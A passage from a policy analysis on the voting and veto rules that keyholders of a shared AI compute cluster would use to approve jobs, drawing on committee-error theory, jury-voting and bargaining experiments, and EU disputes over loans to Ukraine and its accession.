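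The last row shows that a 5-of-7 rule beats 4-of-5 on both counts. This is because the two extra reviewers bring more information, while a higher threshold only changes how the group uses the information it has. The gain depends on finding two more parties who are as competent as the first five and make their mistakes independently, and such parties may be scarce.

### How costly a misuse has to be

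To choose between these rules, the drafter has to weigh a misuse against a refused request. Assume that one request in 1,000 is a misuse, and count every cost in refused legitimate requests. For 1,000 requests, the expected cost of each rule is then:

| Cost of one misuse | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 | 5-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | 82 | 409 |
| 100,000 | 865 | 127 | 410 |
| 1,000,000 | 8,569 | 541 | 419 |

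Moving from 4-of-5 to 5-of-5 changes the outcome only for requests with exactly four approvals. A legitimate request gets exactly four approvals 32.8% of the time and a misuse only 0.045% of the time, a ratio of 729 to 1. There are also 999 legitimate requests for every misuse, so requiring a fifth signature blocks about 730,000 legitimate requests for each misuse it stops. The same reasoning gives a ratio of 9 to 1 for the fourth signature, or about 9,000 legitimate requests for each misuse. So 4-of-5 is the best rule when a misuse does between about 9,000 and 730,000 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate request. Below that range it is better to require fewer signatures, and above it to require all five.

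For other guesses, let r be the share of requests that are misuses, a the chance that a keyholder wrongly approves one, and b the chance that a keyholder wrongly refuses a legitimate request. Moving from m signatures to m + 1 pays off when a misuse costs more than

((1 − r) / r) × ((1 − b) / a)^m × (b / (1 − a))^(n − m)

refused requests. If one request in 100 is a misuse, both break-even points fall to about a tenth of their former values.

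Whether to require unanimity depends on how much a refusal costs and how much damage a misuse could do. If a refusal costs a small laboratory $50,000 in delay, 4-of-5 is the best rule for misuses that do between about $450 million and $36 billion of damage. If a refusal costs a big developer a week of idle chips at $2 million a day, unanimity is worth the delay only when a misuse would do more than $10 trillion of damage. At that threshold, unanimity makes sense to someone who fears that a training run could kill a large part of humanity, but it should not to someone who worries about fraud or ordinary cyberattacks.

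The drafter should ask for fewer signatures if the keyholders are cautious. Suppose each of the five is warier, wrongly approving a misuse only 2% of the time but wrongly refusing 20% of legitimate requests. Under 3-of-5, 0.008% of misuses then get through and the cluster turns away 5.8% of legitimate requests. Both rates are lower than under 4-of-5 with the original keyholders. With these warier keyholders, requiring a fourth signature is worthwhile only if a misuse does more harm than about 2.7 million refused requests.

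This calculation comes from an old line of research on committee errors. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied groups that accept a project when a set number of members approve it, and weighed the good projects they reject against the bad ones they accept. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, allowed members' skill to differ and found that the best rule weights each member's vote based on the odds of that member being right. A keyholder who is right 99% of the time has odds of 99 to 1, while two who are each right 90% of the time have combined odds of 81 to 1, so the first keyholder's vote should outweigh the other two together. Giving every keyholder an equal vote wastes some of that skill, although states would probably reject any ranking of their competence.

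People seem to take these costs into account roughly as they should when choosing a voting rule. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) had groups choose their own rules. The groups tended to choose less restrictive rules when reaching a decision was expensive and a bad decision did little harm to those who had opposed it. They also earned higher profits under less restrictive rules. This is little reassurance for a cluster, where a bad decision could do enormous harm to people who have no vote.

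### Mistakes that keyholders share

The most important assumption in the first table, that keyholders judge independently, is also the least likely to hold. Suppose 1% of misuses deceive all five keyholders, perhaps because the developer has forged the test results they all rely on, and the keyholders judge the other 99% independently, as before. The share of misuse that gets through is then 1.85% under 3-of-5, 1.05% under 4-of-5 and 1.00% under 5-of-5.

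Requiring a fifth signature now prevents only about 4% of the misuse that 4-of-5 lets through, while the share of legitimate requests refused still rises from 8% to 41%.

The break-even point hardly changes, because the fifth signature stops nearly as many misuses as it did before. A drafter who considers one misuse as bad as a million refused requests would still prefer unanimity, but by a margin of about 1% instead of 23%. Lowering the chance of a shared deception from 1% to 0.95% would stop more misuse than the fifth signature does, without turning away any legitimate work. Paying for a second, separate set of tests is therefore probably better than spending political effort on getting a fifth party to sign.

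Two keyholders can also make the same mistakes because they rely on the same source. Suppose two of the five have no technical staff and follow the same testing company's advice. Under 4-of-5, the share of misuse that gets through rises from 0.046% to 0.28%, and the share of legitimate requests turned away rises from 8.1% to 12.5%. The testing company also gains a veto, since the other three keyholders cannot supply four signatures. Nothing in the agreement would reveal this, so a drafter should require each keyholder to name the experts and data it relies on.

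He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, argue for using different kinds of reviewers. In their authorization system for AI agents that change cloud computing systems, several evaluators examine the same structured record of a proposed action before the agent gets temporary permission. A policy checker may apply the written rule correctly but to out-of-date information about the system. A simulator may model the ordinary case but omit a protected resource, and a human reviewer who understands the purpose may miss a malformed entry. He and Yu do not measure how often such evaluators fail together. On a cluster, the equivalent would be one keyholder who investigates the customer, another who inspects the code and a third who tests the model during training.

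Outvoting a keyholder is also more dangerous when the keyholders have different expertise. If only the biosecurity agency can recognise a weapons project, approvals from the other four keyholders are poor evidence that the job is safe, but under a 4-of-5 rule they are enough to start it. A mixed group therefore needs a way for a keyholder to signal that its objection is much stronger than an ordinary doubt.

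### Voting against one's own evidence

The calculations so far assume that each keyholder votes according to its own evidence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, showed why a rational juror might not do so when a conviction must be unanimous. Under that rule, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A juror with doubts may therefore vote to convict, reasoning that if the vote matters, the others have all seen signs of guilt and are probably right. But the others can reason the same way, so their votes are weaker evidence of guilt than they appear.

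Suppose three people vote on a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad and passes only if all three approve. They dislike both kinds of mistake equally, and each has a private clue that is right two times out of three. If everyone followed their clue, a bad proposal would pass 4% of the time. But a voter whose clue suggests the proposal is bad would then affect the outcome only when the other two have good clues. Two good clues and one bad one make the proposal good with a probability of two thirds, so that voter should approve. If everyone always approved, though, the votes would carry no information, and a voter with a bad clue would do better to reject. In equilibrium, where no voter can do better by changing strategy, voters with a bad clue approve 32% of the time and a bad proposal passes 16% of the time.

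A larger group makes this worse. A bad proposal passes a unanimous vote 21% of the time with six voters and 23% of the time with twelve. If seven votes out of twelve were enough, it would pass only 7% of the time. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a later paper on the same problem, uses the term "Jury Paradox" for the finding that, under unanimity, the chance of convicting an innocent person never falls towards zero, however large the jury.

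For the five keyholders, the effect depends on how bad a misuse is compared with a refused request. Suppose they all accept that one misuse is as bad as 20,000 refused requests. If all five must approve, a keyholder with evidence of misuse would still approve about 17% of the time.

| Rule and behaviour | Misuse that gets through | Legitimate requests turned away |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-5, keyholders follow their evidence | 0.001% | 41% |
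| 5-of-5, keyholders vote strategically | 0.098% | 35% |
| 4-of-5, keyholders follow their evidence | 0.046% | 8.1% |

With strategic voting, unanimity does worse than 4-of-5 on both counts. Under 4-of-5, no keyholder gains by departing from its evidence at this level of harm from misuse. Under unanimity, a doubting keyholder faces the same question as the rule's drafter, whether four approvals and one refusal are enough to run the job. If weighing misuses against refused requests favors 4-of-5, the answer is yes, and the doubter has a reason to sign. That reason weakens as the harm from a misuse grows. If a misuse is as bad as 100,000 refused requests, unanimity with strategic voting lets through 0.012% of misuses, fewer than 4-of-5 does. Above 730,000, keyholders under unanimity simply follow their evidence.

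The argument holds only if keyholders want the same thing and care only about the outcome. A regulator whose minister will blame it for signing a disastrous job has a reason to refuse whether or not its vote is decisive. That incentive pushes the other way, towards blocking too many jobs.

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in a laboratory with groups of three or six, who voted under majority or unanimity rule, with or without prior discussion. Under unanimity, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of a conviction even though their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. Contrary to the theory, however, groups convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. A model in which people usually, but not always, choose the better option could explain both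 findings. Such mistakes matter because a single mistaken vote to acquit blocks a unanimous conviction but seldom changes a majority decision.

Subjects in these experiments usually know how reliable their clues are, but keyholders will not. Li and Suzuki (2015), in *Jury Voting without Objective Probability*, removed that information and still found strategic voting. Keyholders will therefore probably vote strategically too, and a drafter should expect less protection from unanimity than the 0.001% in the first table implies. The experiments do not support the claim that unanimity is less safe than a majority in a small group.

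*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 1997) adds two features of real trials to a model of jury voting, discussion before the vote and the possibility of a mistrial. With either one, under some conditions, jurors do best by voting honestly, and unanimity then makes fewer errors than any other rule. Keyholders would certainly talk to each other. But *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) points out that discussion works only if the members have very similar preferences, and a company that profits from running the cluster does not share an auditor's preferences.

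Resubmitting a refused request is the closest thing a cluster has to a retrial. If the five keyholders reviewed each refused request afresh, up to three times, 5-of-5 would let through 0.003% of misuses and turn away 6.9% of legitimate requests. Both rates are lower than under a single 4-of-5 vote. But a keyholder who misreads a file once will probably misread it again. An attacker can also keep changing a request until everyone accepts it. Under 4-of-5, if mistakes were independent between attempts, twenty attempts would raise the chance of success from 0.046% to 0.9%. An agreement that allows resubmission should therefore limit the number of attempts and show the keyholders every earlier version.

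### Separating a vote against from a veto

Under unanimity, a keyholder with a mild doubt has to either hide it or stop the job. Bouton and colleagues studied a rule that lets each member consent, dissent or veto. A proposal passes if at least a set number consent and nobody vetoes, so members can register a doubt without deciding the outcome by themselves.

In the example of three voters, with two consents required, those with a bad clue simply dissent. The group then makes the same decision as it would if everyone had shared their clues, and it is right 74% of the time. Strategic voters under unanimity are right 65% of the time. (Bouton and colleagues put unanimity's rate of right decisions at 88%, which is the ratio of these two figures.)

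Bouton and colleagues also prove that when the members who care about the merits weigh mistakes alike, everyone does at least as well under majority rule with a veto as under unanimity, even after learning their own interests and evidence. So nobody has a reason to oppose switching from unanimity, and members who insist on a veto keep it. The two rules perform equally only when a single bad clue is strong enough to outweigh good clues from everyone else. For any given quality of evidence, some number of required consents produces the best possible decisions.

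The proof takes the veto as given. In the model, some members always prefer the status quo and always use their vetoes, which the comparison counts as legitimate protection of their interests. On a cluster, such a member could be the regulator whose ministry is fighting over steel tariffs, and the new rule would not stop that regulator from blocking the hospitals. The result therefore helps a drafter whose parties have already refused to join without a veto, but it does not show that a drafter should offer one.

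The model also has a second equilibrium in which nobody uses the option to dissent. Members with a bad clue sometimes consent and sometimes veto, as they would under unanimity, with the same outcome. Bouton and colleagues find this equilibrium less plausible, but cautious institutions could easily start using the veto for ordinary doubts, so the agreement should say what a veto is for. The five-keyholder figures give a possible standard. If one misuse is as bad as 20,000 refused requests, one keyholder's evidence should override four approvals only when it is more than about 330 times as likely to turn up with a misuse as with a legitimate job. An ordinary doubt in the model is 9 times as likely. A leaked message describing the planned weapon would probably meet the standard, while unease about the customer would not.

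Adding a veto to majority rule can help even a group in which nobody needs protection, because one member sometimes has far better evidence than the rest. This would solve the biosecurity agency's problem, since it could vote no over ordinary doubts and use its veto when it recognises a weapons project. Bouton and colleagues also suggest a softer version, in which a proposal fails only if more than a set number of members object strongly. They expect it to work similarly but have not proved it. With five keyholders, letting a job proceed despite one strong objection would prevent any single party from blocking it, but the group would sometimes overrule the one party that knows the job is dangerous.

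Building a separate veto into the hardware is difficult because the operator could block a veto message just as it could block a stop order. The chips would therefore have to require, along with four approvals, a signed statement from every keyholder that it does not veto the job. If a keyholder is unreachable, the job stops, just as under 5-of-5. Keyholders could reduce this problem by signing statements in advance for routine types of work, and the agreement could require a fresh one only for a short list of dangerous training runs. Misuse of a run on that list could plausibly do more harm than 730,000 refused requests. For everything else, four signatures, or three, should be enough.

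### What a vote gives away

The closest test on AI systems is in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026), a November 2026 preprint by a consultant working alone. It is about who may change a decision rule that several companies share, such as a voltage limit for transistors in spacecraft. A small neural network applies the rule, and each company has private test records that show where the rule is wrong. The setup resembles an arrangement where keyholders approve changes to the chips' rules but not individual jobs. In a pilot on synthetic data, O'Hare let the companies vote on each other's proposed changes.

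Under majority voting, a hostile edit that harmed one company passed with the votes of the two it did not affect. When two companies wanted opposite corrections, each correction passed in turn, so the shared rule flipped back and forth. Under unanimity, three companies with conflicting needs would all accept only one change, which fell into a gap in one company's records and broke as many cases as it fixed. When O'Hare added errors to the records, a company that was wrong vetoed a correct change in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases.

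These failures show a weakness in the error table, which treats a wrong approval as a random mistake that every keyholder is equally likely to make. O'Hare's companies approved harmful edits because somebody else would suffer the harm. Members would be just as indifferent to a cluster job that steals trade secrets from another member's industry, and under 4-of-5 the other four could authorize it. When misuse is aimed at one member, that member's judgement matters much more than the others', which is another argument for a veto on narrowly defined grounds.

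The votes also revealed secrets. One company proposed changes, watched how another voted, and after nine attempts estimated the other's private limit at 37, when the true value was 38. Publishing only the total vote did not always prevent this, because when a third company had no relevant records, the total revealed the other company's vote. On a cluster, a state could submit a series of slightly different requests to learn what another state's intelligence services can detect. Written reasons for each refusal help to expose keyholders who refuse for gain, but they would disclose even more. The reasons could go to an independent reviewer instead of the other keyholders, and the agreement could limit how many similar requests one party may submit.

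The pilot is small, and its companies followed fixed rules instead of bargaining, so the 32 vetoes in 200 cases do not predict how often real keyholders would err. O'Hare tried letting a veto stand only if an outside laboratory confirmed the disputed measurements. This resolved the conflicts and disclosed between 1 and 13 records, but the simulated laboratory was always right. O'Hare's final design replaces voting with a neutral body that tests each change against reference cases no company chose. O'Hare knows of no application for which a collection of such cases exists yet, and none exists for judging AI training runs.

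## Limiting what a keyholder can extract for its signature

Whatever threshold the drafter chooses, the others will sometimes need one particular keyholder's signature. What that keyholder can demand in return depends on how much delay would hurt the others, and hardly at all on what it contributes.

### What a missing signature is worth

Under a 5-of-5 rule, the company that would lose $60 million in a thirty-day delay needs every keyholder's signature. An auditor that spends three weeks testing a planned run could therefore ask for the same amount as a ministry that reads a two-page summary. If the delay costs the ministry nothing and both sides bargain with equal skill and patience, they would settle at about $30 million, half the company's loss.

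The price falls if the delay hurts the keyholder too. Suppose researchers in the ministry's country use the cluster and would lose $20 million over the thirty days. An immediate agreement saves the two sides $80 million between them. If they share that equally, the company pays $20 million and each side is $40 million better off. Under equal bargaining the price is half the difference between the two losses, so a drafter can lower it by reducing the operator's loss from delay or increasing the keyholder's.

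A veto may do the most damage by deterring a company from building a cluster at all. Suppose a cluster costs $1 billion to build and would earn $1.4 billion. Once the company has spent the money, a keyholder who can block all use can bargain over the full $1.4 billion. An equal split would leave the company with $700 million, a loss of $300 million. A company that foresees this won't build the cluster, and no refusal will ever be logged. If the two sides settle the terms before construction starts, they bargain over the $400 million profit instead, and an equal split still gives the company a $200 million gain.

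### When every keyholder charges

Hold-up gets worse when several parties can do it at once. Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, model this with a parking lot next to a village. One owner issues green permits, another issues red ones, and nobody may park without both. They call this an anticommons. Too many people can forbid use of the resource, so it stands idle, the opposite of the overuse that wears out a commons.

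In a simple version, the share of customers who still want access is Q = 1 − P, where P is the total price and 1 is the most anyone would pay. Each of n permit holders sets its own fee p to earn as much as possible, taking the other fees as given. A holder raises its fee until the gain from the remaining customers equals the loss from those who leave, which happens when p = Q. If all the holders charge the same fee, p = 1 − np, so each fee and the share of customers who get access both equal 1/(n + 1).

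Now imagine 100 customers who each want a week on the cluster, worth anything from almost nothing to $1 million, spread evenly.

| Keyholders who charge | Fee of each | Total price | Customers served | Fees collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | 50 | $25 million |
| 2 | $333,000 | $667,000 | 33 | $22 million |
| 5 | $167,000 | $833,000 | 17 | $14 million |

Five keyholders serve a third as many customers as one would, and they also earn less. When one raises its fee, it drives away customers who would have paid the other four as well, and it ignores that loss. All five would earn more by sharing one joint fee of $500,000, but Buchanan and Yoon assume that the holders do not trust each other enough to agree on one. As the number of holders grows, use falls towards zero. Buchanan and Yoon borrow the idea from the legal scholar Michael Heller, who used it to explain why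 buildings in Moscow stood empty after 1990 while kiosks filled the pavements outside. Anyone who wanted to use a building needed permission from several agencies, any of which could refuse.

Buchanan and Yoon acknowledge that their model only partly fits officials. An official may not be able to keep a fee, may be allowed to refuse "only with cause", and may want something other than money. A "genuine zealot" may ignore any offer of compensation. The one-sixth figure is therefore not a forecast for a cluster with five keyholders. The direction of the effect should still hold even if the fee is a favour to a ministry, because each ministry ignores the harm its demand does to the others.

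In the model, customers can also return a permit for a refund if the total price is too high. Without refunds, the keyholder who signs last has the most leverage, because the company has already paid the other four and will pay nearly as much as the job is still worth. Signatures should therefore take effect together, and the company should owe no concessions until the last one arrives.

All of this depends on every permit being necessary. Under a 4-of-5 rule, an operator can leave out the most expensive keyholder. If all five ask $100,000, each can guarantee being chosen by asking slightly less, and the others then have to lower their fees too, until the fee reaches zero. In theory, a single spare keyholder removes the fee, as long as all five can sign and no two of them act together. Two acting together could block approval, but each would be tempted to make a separate deal with the operator.

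The same competition rewards keyholders for being lenient as well as for charging less, because an operator will go to the four who ask the fewest questions. To limit this, every request should go to all five keyholders, and the operator should have no right to choose its reviewers. This does not solve the problem in agreements that some party refuses to join without a veto.

### Patience, and what the laboratory adds

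A single veto holder on a committee has another advantage, which grows with patience. In a simple example, three people divide a pot of money. One of them, picked at random, proposes a split, which passes if two people vote for it, including the veto holder. If it fails, the pot shrinks and a new proposer is picked at random. The two ordinary members compete to be the second vote, so either can be won over with a small share, but the veto holder's vote is always needed.

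If a fraction d of the pot survives each failed vote, the veto holder can expect a share of (2 − d)/(6 − 5d). That is 43% when half the pot disappears after each failure and 84% when only 5% does. As the loss from delay approaches zero, the veto holder's share approaches the whole pot. A keyholder that loses little by waiting, such as an international body without chips of its own, is in the same position.

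Sung (2007), in *Dissertation abstract*, tested these two speeds in the laboratory using Winter's 1996 framework. The pot shrank by 50% after a failed proposal in "urgent" committees and by 5% in "non-urgent" ones. *Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) reports that committees with a veto player took longer to decide and reached less consensus than those without one. A veto also made the right to propose much more valuable, and ordinary members were much more willing to compromise than veto players. The theory predicts most of these results but not the delay, since fully rational bargainers would agree at once.

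Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, compared majority rule with unanimity in a bargaining game where delay was costly. Unanimity caused more delay because every member had to accept and because each member was more likely to reject an offer. For example, if two people each independently accept an offer 90% of the time, both accept 81% of the time. If unanimity lowers each person's rate to 80%, both accept only 64% of the time. Members probably reject more offers under unanimity because holding out cannot get them excluded from the deal, as it can under majority rule.

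Miller and Vanberg's *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014) reports that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority and unanimity rule. Unanimity again caused more delay, but contrary to expectation the gap was no wider in large groups. A drafter who adds keyholders should expect slower agreement even without a unanimity rule.

These experiments support the direction of the effect but are weak evidence of its size on a real cluster. Participants are usually students who bargain anonymously for small sums and never meet again. Keyholders would deal with each other for years, so one that gives in once may face the same demand every year. They would also answer to ministers or shareholders who might punish a compromise. An idle cluster would hurt some keyholders and barely affect others, whereas the laboratory pot shrinks for everyone. Some keyholders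 could also threaten others with measures outside the negotiation, such as tariffs, which students cannot do.

Most real agreements also stay in force until the parties replace them. *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power* finds that bargaining under this condition always has an equilibrium in which the veto player ends up with almost everything, whatever the initial division. For example, suppose the veto player has 40 units and B and C have 30 each. The veto player first proposes 55 for itself and 45 for B, and B votes yes. Next it proposes 90 for itself and 10 for C, who accepts because the first deal left C with nothing. It then proposes 95 for itself and 5 for B, who lost everything in the second deal. Each deal gives two members more than they had, and the veto player would block any deal that reduced its share.

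If a regulator obtained a tenth of a cluster's time for its universities, and nobody could withdraw it without the regulator's signature, the regulator would enter the next dispute with that tenth and could only gain more. Concessions should therefore end on a fixed date, even though each expiry gives the parties something new to argue about.

### The loans to Ukraine

Governments in the European Union bargain in the same way, while a country at war waits for the result. They decide many questions by weighted majority, but the seven-year budget and the steps towards admitting a new member need all 27 to agree.

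In December 2025, EU leaders decided to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine. Hungary, Czechia and Slovakia obtained an exemption, so they are not liable for the loan and pay no interest on it, according to B.T.'s *Kun 24 EU-lande stiller sig bag Ukraine-lån på topmøde* (2026). Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, let the loan through because it cost his country nothing, as The Irish Times' *Viktor Orbán may be gone, but Europe's Ukraine funding headache remains* (2026) explains. Hungary kept its veto, however, and used it to delay the loan, according to Euronews' *Az egyhangúság csapdája* (2026). EU governments approved the package only in April 2026.

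The European Commission, the EU's executive, later proposed another €45 billion for 2027, with up to €25 billion for defence and up to €20 billion for the rest of Ukraine's budget. At a summit on 26 and 27 November 2026, 24 of the 27 countries supported it, though Bulgaria backed only the non-military part. The same three countries refused. According to The Straits Times' *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (2026), the loan itself can pass with 24 votes, but the financial guarantee behind the borrowing needs approval from all 27 governments.

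A 4-of-5 rule for jobs does not stop a single keyholder from blocking them if all five must also approve the budget that pays for the cluster's electricity. Anyone drafting a voting rule therefore has to list every decision a job depends on and find the strictest rule among them.

The three governments gave different reasons. Robert Fico, Slovakia's prime minister, objected that Ukraine would repay the money only after Russia paid war reparations, which he thought would never happen. Péter Magyar, who had replaced Orbán, cited the fragile budget he had inherited. Czech prime minister Andrej Babiš complained that his country would be €3.2 billion worse off under the next EU budget and wanted that money restored before he would approve another loan.

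The Czech demand shows how far a price can exceed the cost of agreeing. Fico put Slovakia's share of the interest on the new loan at about €14 million a year, according to *Prima țară UE care refuză să participe la ajutorul pentru Ucraina*. The Czech economy is two to three times as large, so its share might be about €35 million. Babiš's €3.2 billion, spread over the seven years of the budget, comes to about €460 million a year, or 13 times as much. He also said he feared support for Ukraine would go on for decades, so he may have had more than the loan's interest in mind.

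Germany, the largest contributor, tried to use its own veto. Early in November, Chancellor Friedrich Merz wrote to António Costa, who chairs the leaders' summits, and threatened to block the EU's 2028–2034 budget unless every member committed to long-term support for Ukraine, according to Meduza's *German Chancellor Merz threatens to block EU budget unless four holdouts* (2026). The threat had force because the reluctant countries receive regional funds from that budget. Fico called it "blackmail" and Babiš called it "completely absurd". After 14 hours of talks, the leaders had not agreed on a loan or a budget.

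*The Straits Times* blames the immediate failure more on Merz's condition than on the holdouts. That seems right, since Fico said Slovakia would not stop other countries from lending if it could stay out again. Germany would no longer accept that. So the side blocked by a veto can also link issues, but this attempt put a €1.78 trillion budget at risk along with a €45 billion loan. An operator or state that responds to a keyholder's demand by withholding chips or other services could widen a dispute in the same way.

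Both questions were still open at the start of December 2026. The leaders meet again on 18 and 19 December, according to ETV Bharat's *EU Leaders Divided Over Budget Spending* (2026). Officials hoped to win over the holdouts by adjusting what they receive from the budget, which would amount to paying them for their votes.

### A veto that outlived the government

Many people in Brussels associated Hungary's vetoes with Orbán, who governed for 16 years until Magyar defeated him in 2026. Talks on Ukraine's EU membership sped up after that. The talks cover six clusters of subjects, and the EU opened one in June, another in July and two more in October, according to Mediafax's *Ungaria renunță la veto-ul împotriva Ucrainei* (2026).

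But the new government kept using the veto. In September it made its support conditional on Ukrainian laws to protect minority rights, according to Euronews' *Another Hungarian veto slows Ukraine's EU accession process* (2026). After the parliament of Ukraine, which has a Hungarian minority in its west, changed the law on minority education, Hungary lifted its block on two clusters on 7 October, and the EU opened them six days later. On 27 October Hungary refused to approve the preparatory reports for the last two. It gave no reason, according to *Унгария даде зелена светлина за членството на Украйна и Молдова в ЕС* (2026). EU diplomats suspected that the government did not want to look too soft on Kyiv after years of hostile rhetoric at home. Ukraine's ambassador in Budapest denied that there was a block and said Hungary had only asked for more time.

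Hungary gave way in November, and EU ambassadors approved the reports on the 20th without discussion. But according to UA.News' *Hungary has lifted its veto on moving forward with negotiations* (2026), the EU must still agree unanimously on a common negotiating position for each cluster. Each of the six clusters therefore requires at least two unanimous decisions, which gives every member at least a dozen chances to stop the process before the real bargaining starts.

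The change of government altered how often Hungary used its veto and what it asked for, but the new government kept the veto. A drafter who trusts a keyholder because of its current leaders should ask what their successors could do with the same key. The October delay also shows why counting formal vetoes understates the problem. One side saw the delay as a refusal and another saw it as a request for time, and when a veto threat works, no vote is held.

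Moldova lost time as well. Its talks run alongside Ukraine's, so Hungary's quarrel with Kyiv delayed a country that had no part in it.

### Ways to lower the price

If the parties insist on a veto, the drafter can still limit what a keyholder can demand for its signature. Every remedy weakens something else, and some work only on certain kinds of refusal.

An opt-out lets the other parties go ahead without the one that objects. The EU's enhanced cooperation procedure, for example, lets a group of member states act without the rest. Opt-outs work well when the dispute is over money or responsibility. On a shared cluster, a government that dislikes a military project could keep its own chips out of the job and its name off the approval. It would then have no grounds to demand payment for taking part.

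Somebody has to bear the burden, however, and each exemption makes the next one harder to refuse. The three holdouts pointed to the €90 billion loan when they asked to stay out of the new one, and by then many other leaders had run out of patience. A partial opt-out can also have no real effect. The €45 billion would be a single debt, so it is unclear how Bulgaria could pay only for the civilian part, as The Kyiv Independent's *Why Bulgaria, Czechia, Hungary, and Slovakia are complicating the latest EU push* points out. Fico compared the idea to a firing squad in which some of the guns hold blanks and nobody knows which. Above all, an opt-out cannot answer an objection about safety, because a country that stays out of a dangerous training run is just as exposed to its result.

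Written reasons help to expose a demand, but they do not always make it embarrassing. Babiš stated his demand in public and still held out. Written reasons have more effect if the agreement lists the acceptable ones, so that a refusal over tariffs is void on its face. A keyholder can still give a permitted reason to hide a forbidden one. Hungary's demand about minority schools would probably satisfy any list that allowed a state to protect people it feels responsible for, and the demand may well have been sincere.

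Someone must therefore judge the reasons. An independent panel could review each refusal within ten days and replace the missing signature if it finds no valid ground. The company from the earlier example would then risk at most ten idle days instead of thirty. The most it would pay for the signature would fall from $60 million to $20 million, and an equal bargain from $30 million to $10 million. But a panel that can replace any signature is in effect a master key, so it would be the obvious target for bribery or pressure. It would also need access to any secrets behind the refusal. For the short list of the most dangerous runs, the panel should only publish its opinion and leave the refusal in force.

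The agreement could also forbid keyholders to link a signature to anything outside the cluster. Such a ban is very hard to enforce, since ministers can make these deals privately and leave no record. It would also prevent some good deals. Two parties who care about different things can each give up what matters less to them, as Ukraine and Hungary seem to have roughly done over schools and clusters. The ban would also bind the blocked side, which may have no other way to respond. It may work better to keep the key away from the officials who negotiate other matters. A government could give its key to a technical agency whose head serves a fixed term and takes no instructions on individual jobs, although the same government would choose the next head.

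Another remedy is to settle the benefits in advance. If a keyholder's country receives 5% of the cluster's time by right, a thirty-day standstill costs that country $3 million and everyone else $57 million. The keyholder could then ask for half the difference, $27 million, which is only slightly less than the $30 million it could ask for with no share. A share of 25% would bring the price down to $15 million, but five keyholders cannot each have 25%. Shares also give keyholders a reason to approve everything, because refusing costs them money, so an auditor should instead receive a flat fee for each review, whatever it decides. When the agreement comes up for renewal, all the shares are open to bargaining again.

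A less familiar idea, considered in the dissertation behind the veto experiments, is to restrict veto players' right to make proposals (*Dissertation abstract*). In the three-person model, a veto holder who can only accept or refuse gets nothing, because each refusal shrinks the pot and never gives it a turn to propose a better split. On a cluster, the operator would submit a job and the keyholders could only sign or refuse, without attaching conditions. In practice, everybody would know what the ministry wanted, and a patient ministry could keep refusing until somebody offered it. The rule would also prevent useful conditions, such as an extra safety test, unless the agreement allowed them by name.

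Where the parties will accept a spare signature, it still does more than any of these measures.

### What the veto protects

A veto protects parties that the others would otherwise outvote, but all the remedies treat a refusal as a nuisance. The usual argument for requiring fewer votes, which goes back to Buchanan and Tullock in 1962, is that unanimity makes decisions slow and expensive. Miller and Vanberg present their result as evidence for this argument. But the calculation also includes the harm that a majority can do to those who lose the vote, and an experiment in which people divide a pot of money captures little of that harm.

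A majority can also agree too soon. Eraslan and Merlo showed in 2002 that majority rule is prone to what *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* calls "unjustified agreement". Suppose three parties can divide 100 hours of cluster time now, or 140 hours if they wait a month for new chips. By waiting, each can expect about 47 hours. Under majority rule, one party can offer a second 47 hours now and keep 53 for itself. Both vote yes, the third gets nothing, and the group loses the 40 extra hours. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give each of the others 47 hours and keep only 6, so it prefers to wait. A keyholder that fears being outvoted next month has the same reason to approve a run before its safety tests are complete.

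The EU holdouts also had a reason beyond extorting the others. As *The Kyiv Independent* concedes to Fico, the EU would be liable for the entire loan if Russia pays no reparations and the EU does not use the Russian assets it has frozen. A small country that doubts it will be repaid can fairly ask why the others' vote should bind it. The same worry could keep a major state out of an arrangement that gives it no veto, as Aarne and Petrie expect, and the keyholders would then control none of its clusters. They may have to accept some hold-up to include that state.

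If the drafter has to accept a veto, its form still matters. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory*, found that groups using majority rule with a separate right of veto did better than groups using plain unanimity, as their theory had predicted. The way the rule was presented also changed how people voted. Keyholders will probably veto more often if the agreement calls a veto an ordinary "no" than if they have to sign a statement naming the listed harm they expect.

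A veto is easiest to defend when the party using it stands to lose its own chips, data or money. It is hardest to defend when that party loses nothing by refusing and the refusal harms someone outside the dispute, as it did Moldova.

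## What consensus-based international organizations show about paralysis

The EU's disputes over Ukraine show how a veto can delay particular decisions. Political scientists have also compared many organizations to find out whether those that let a single member block a decision make fewer decisions.

### Majority voting and output

*Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) counts the decisions that the main governing bodies of 30 organizations, half global and half regional, took each year from 1980 to 2011. Because raw totals would mostly reflect what each organization does (the EU takes several hundred decisions a year, the International Whaling Commission about a dozen), the study compares each organization with its own past. A short-term index compares a year's output with the previous three years, and a long-term index compares it with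 all earlier years. The study also scores voting rules on a measure called pooling, which is lowest where every state has a veto and rises as a state needs more allies to block a decision.

More pooling was associated with higher output on the long-term index. An increase in the pooling score from 0.12 (the sample's lower quartile) to 0.37 (the upper quartile) was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the output index. For scale, a rise of 0.04 in the EU's output index between 2010 and 2011 meant about 120 more decisions.

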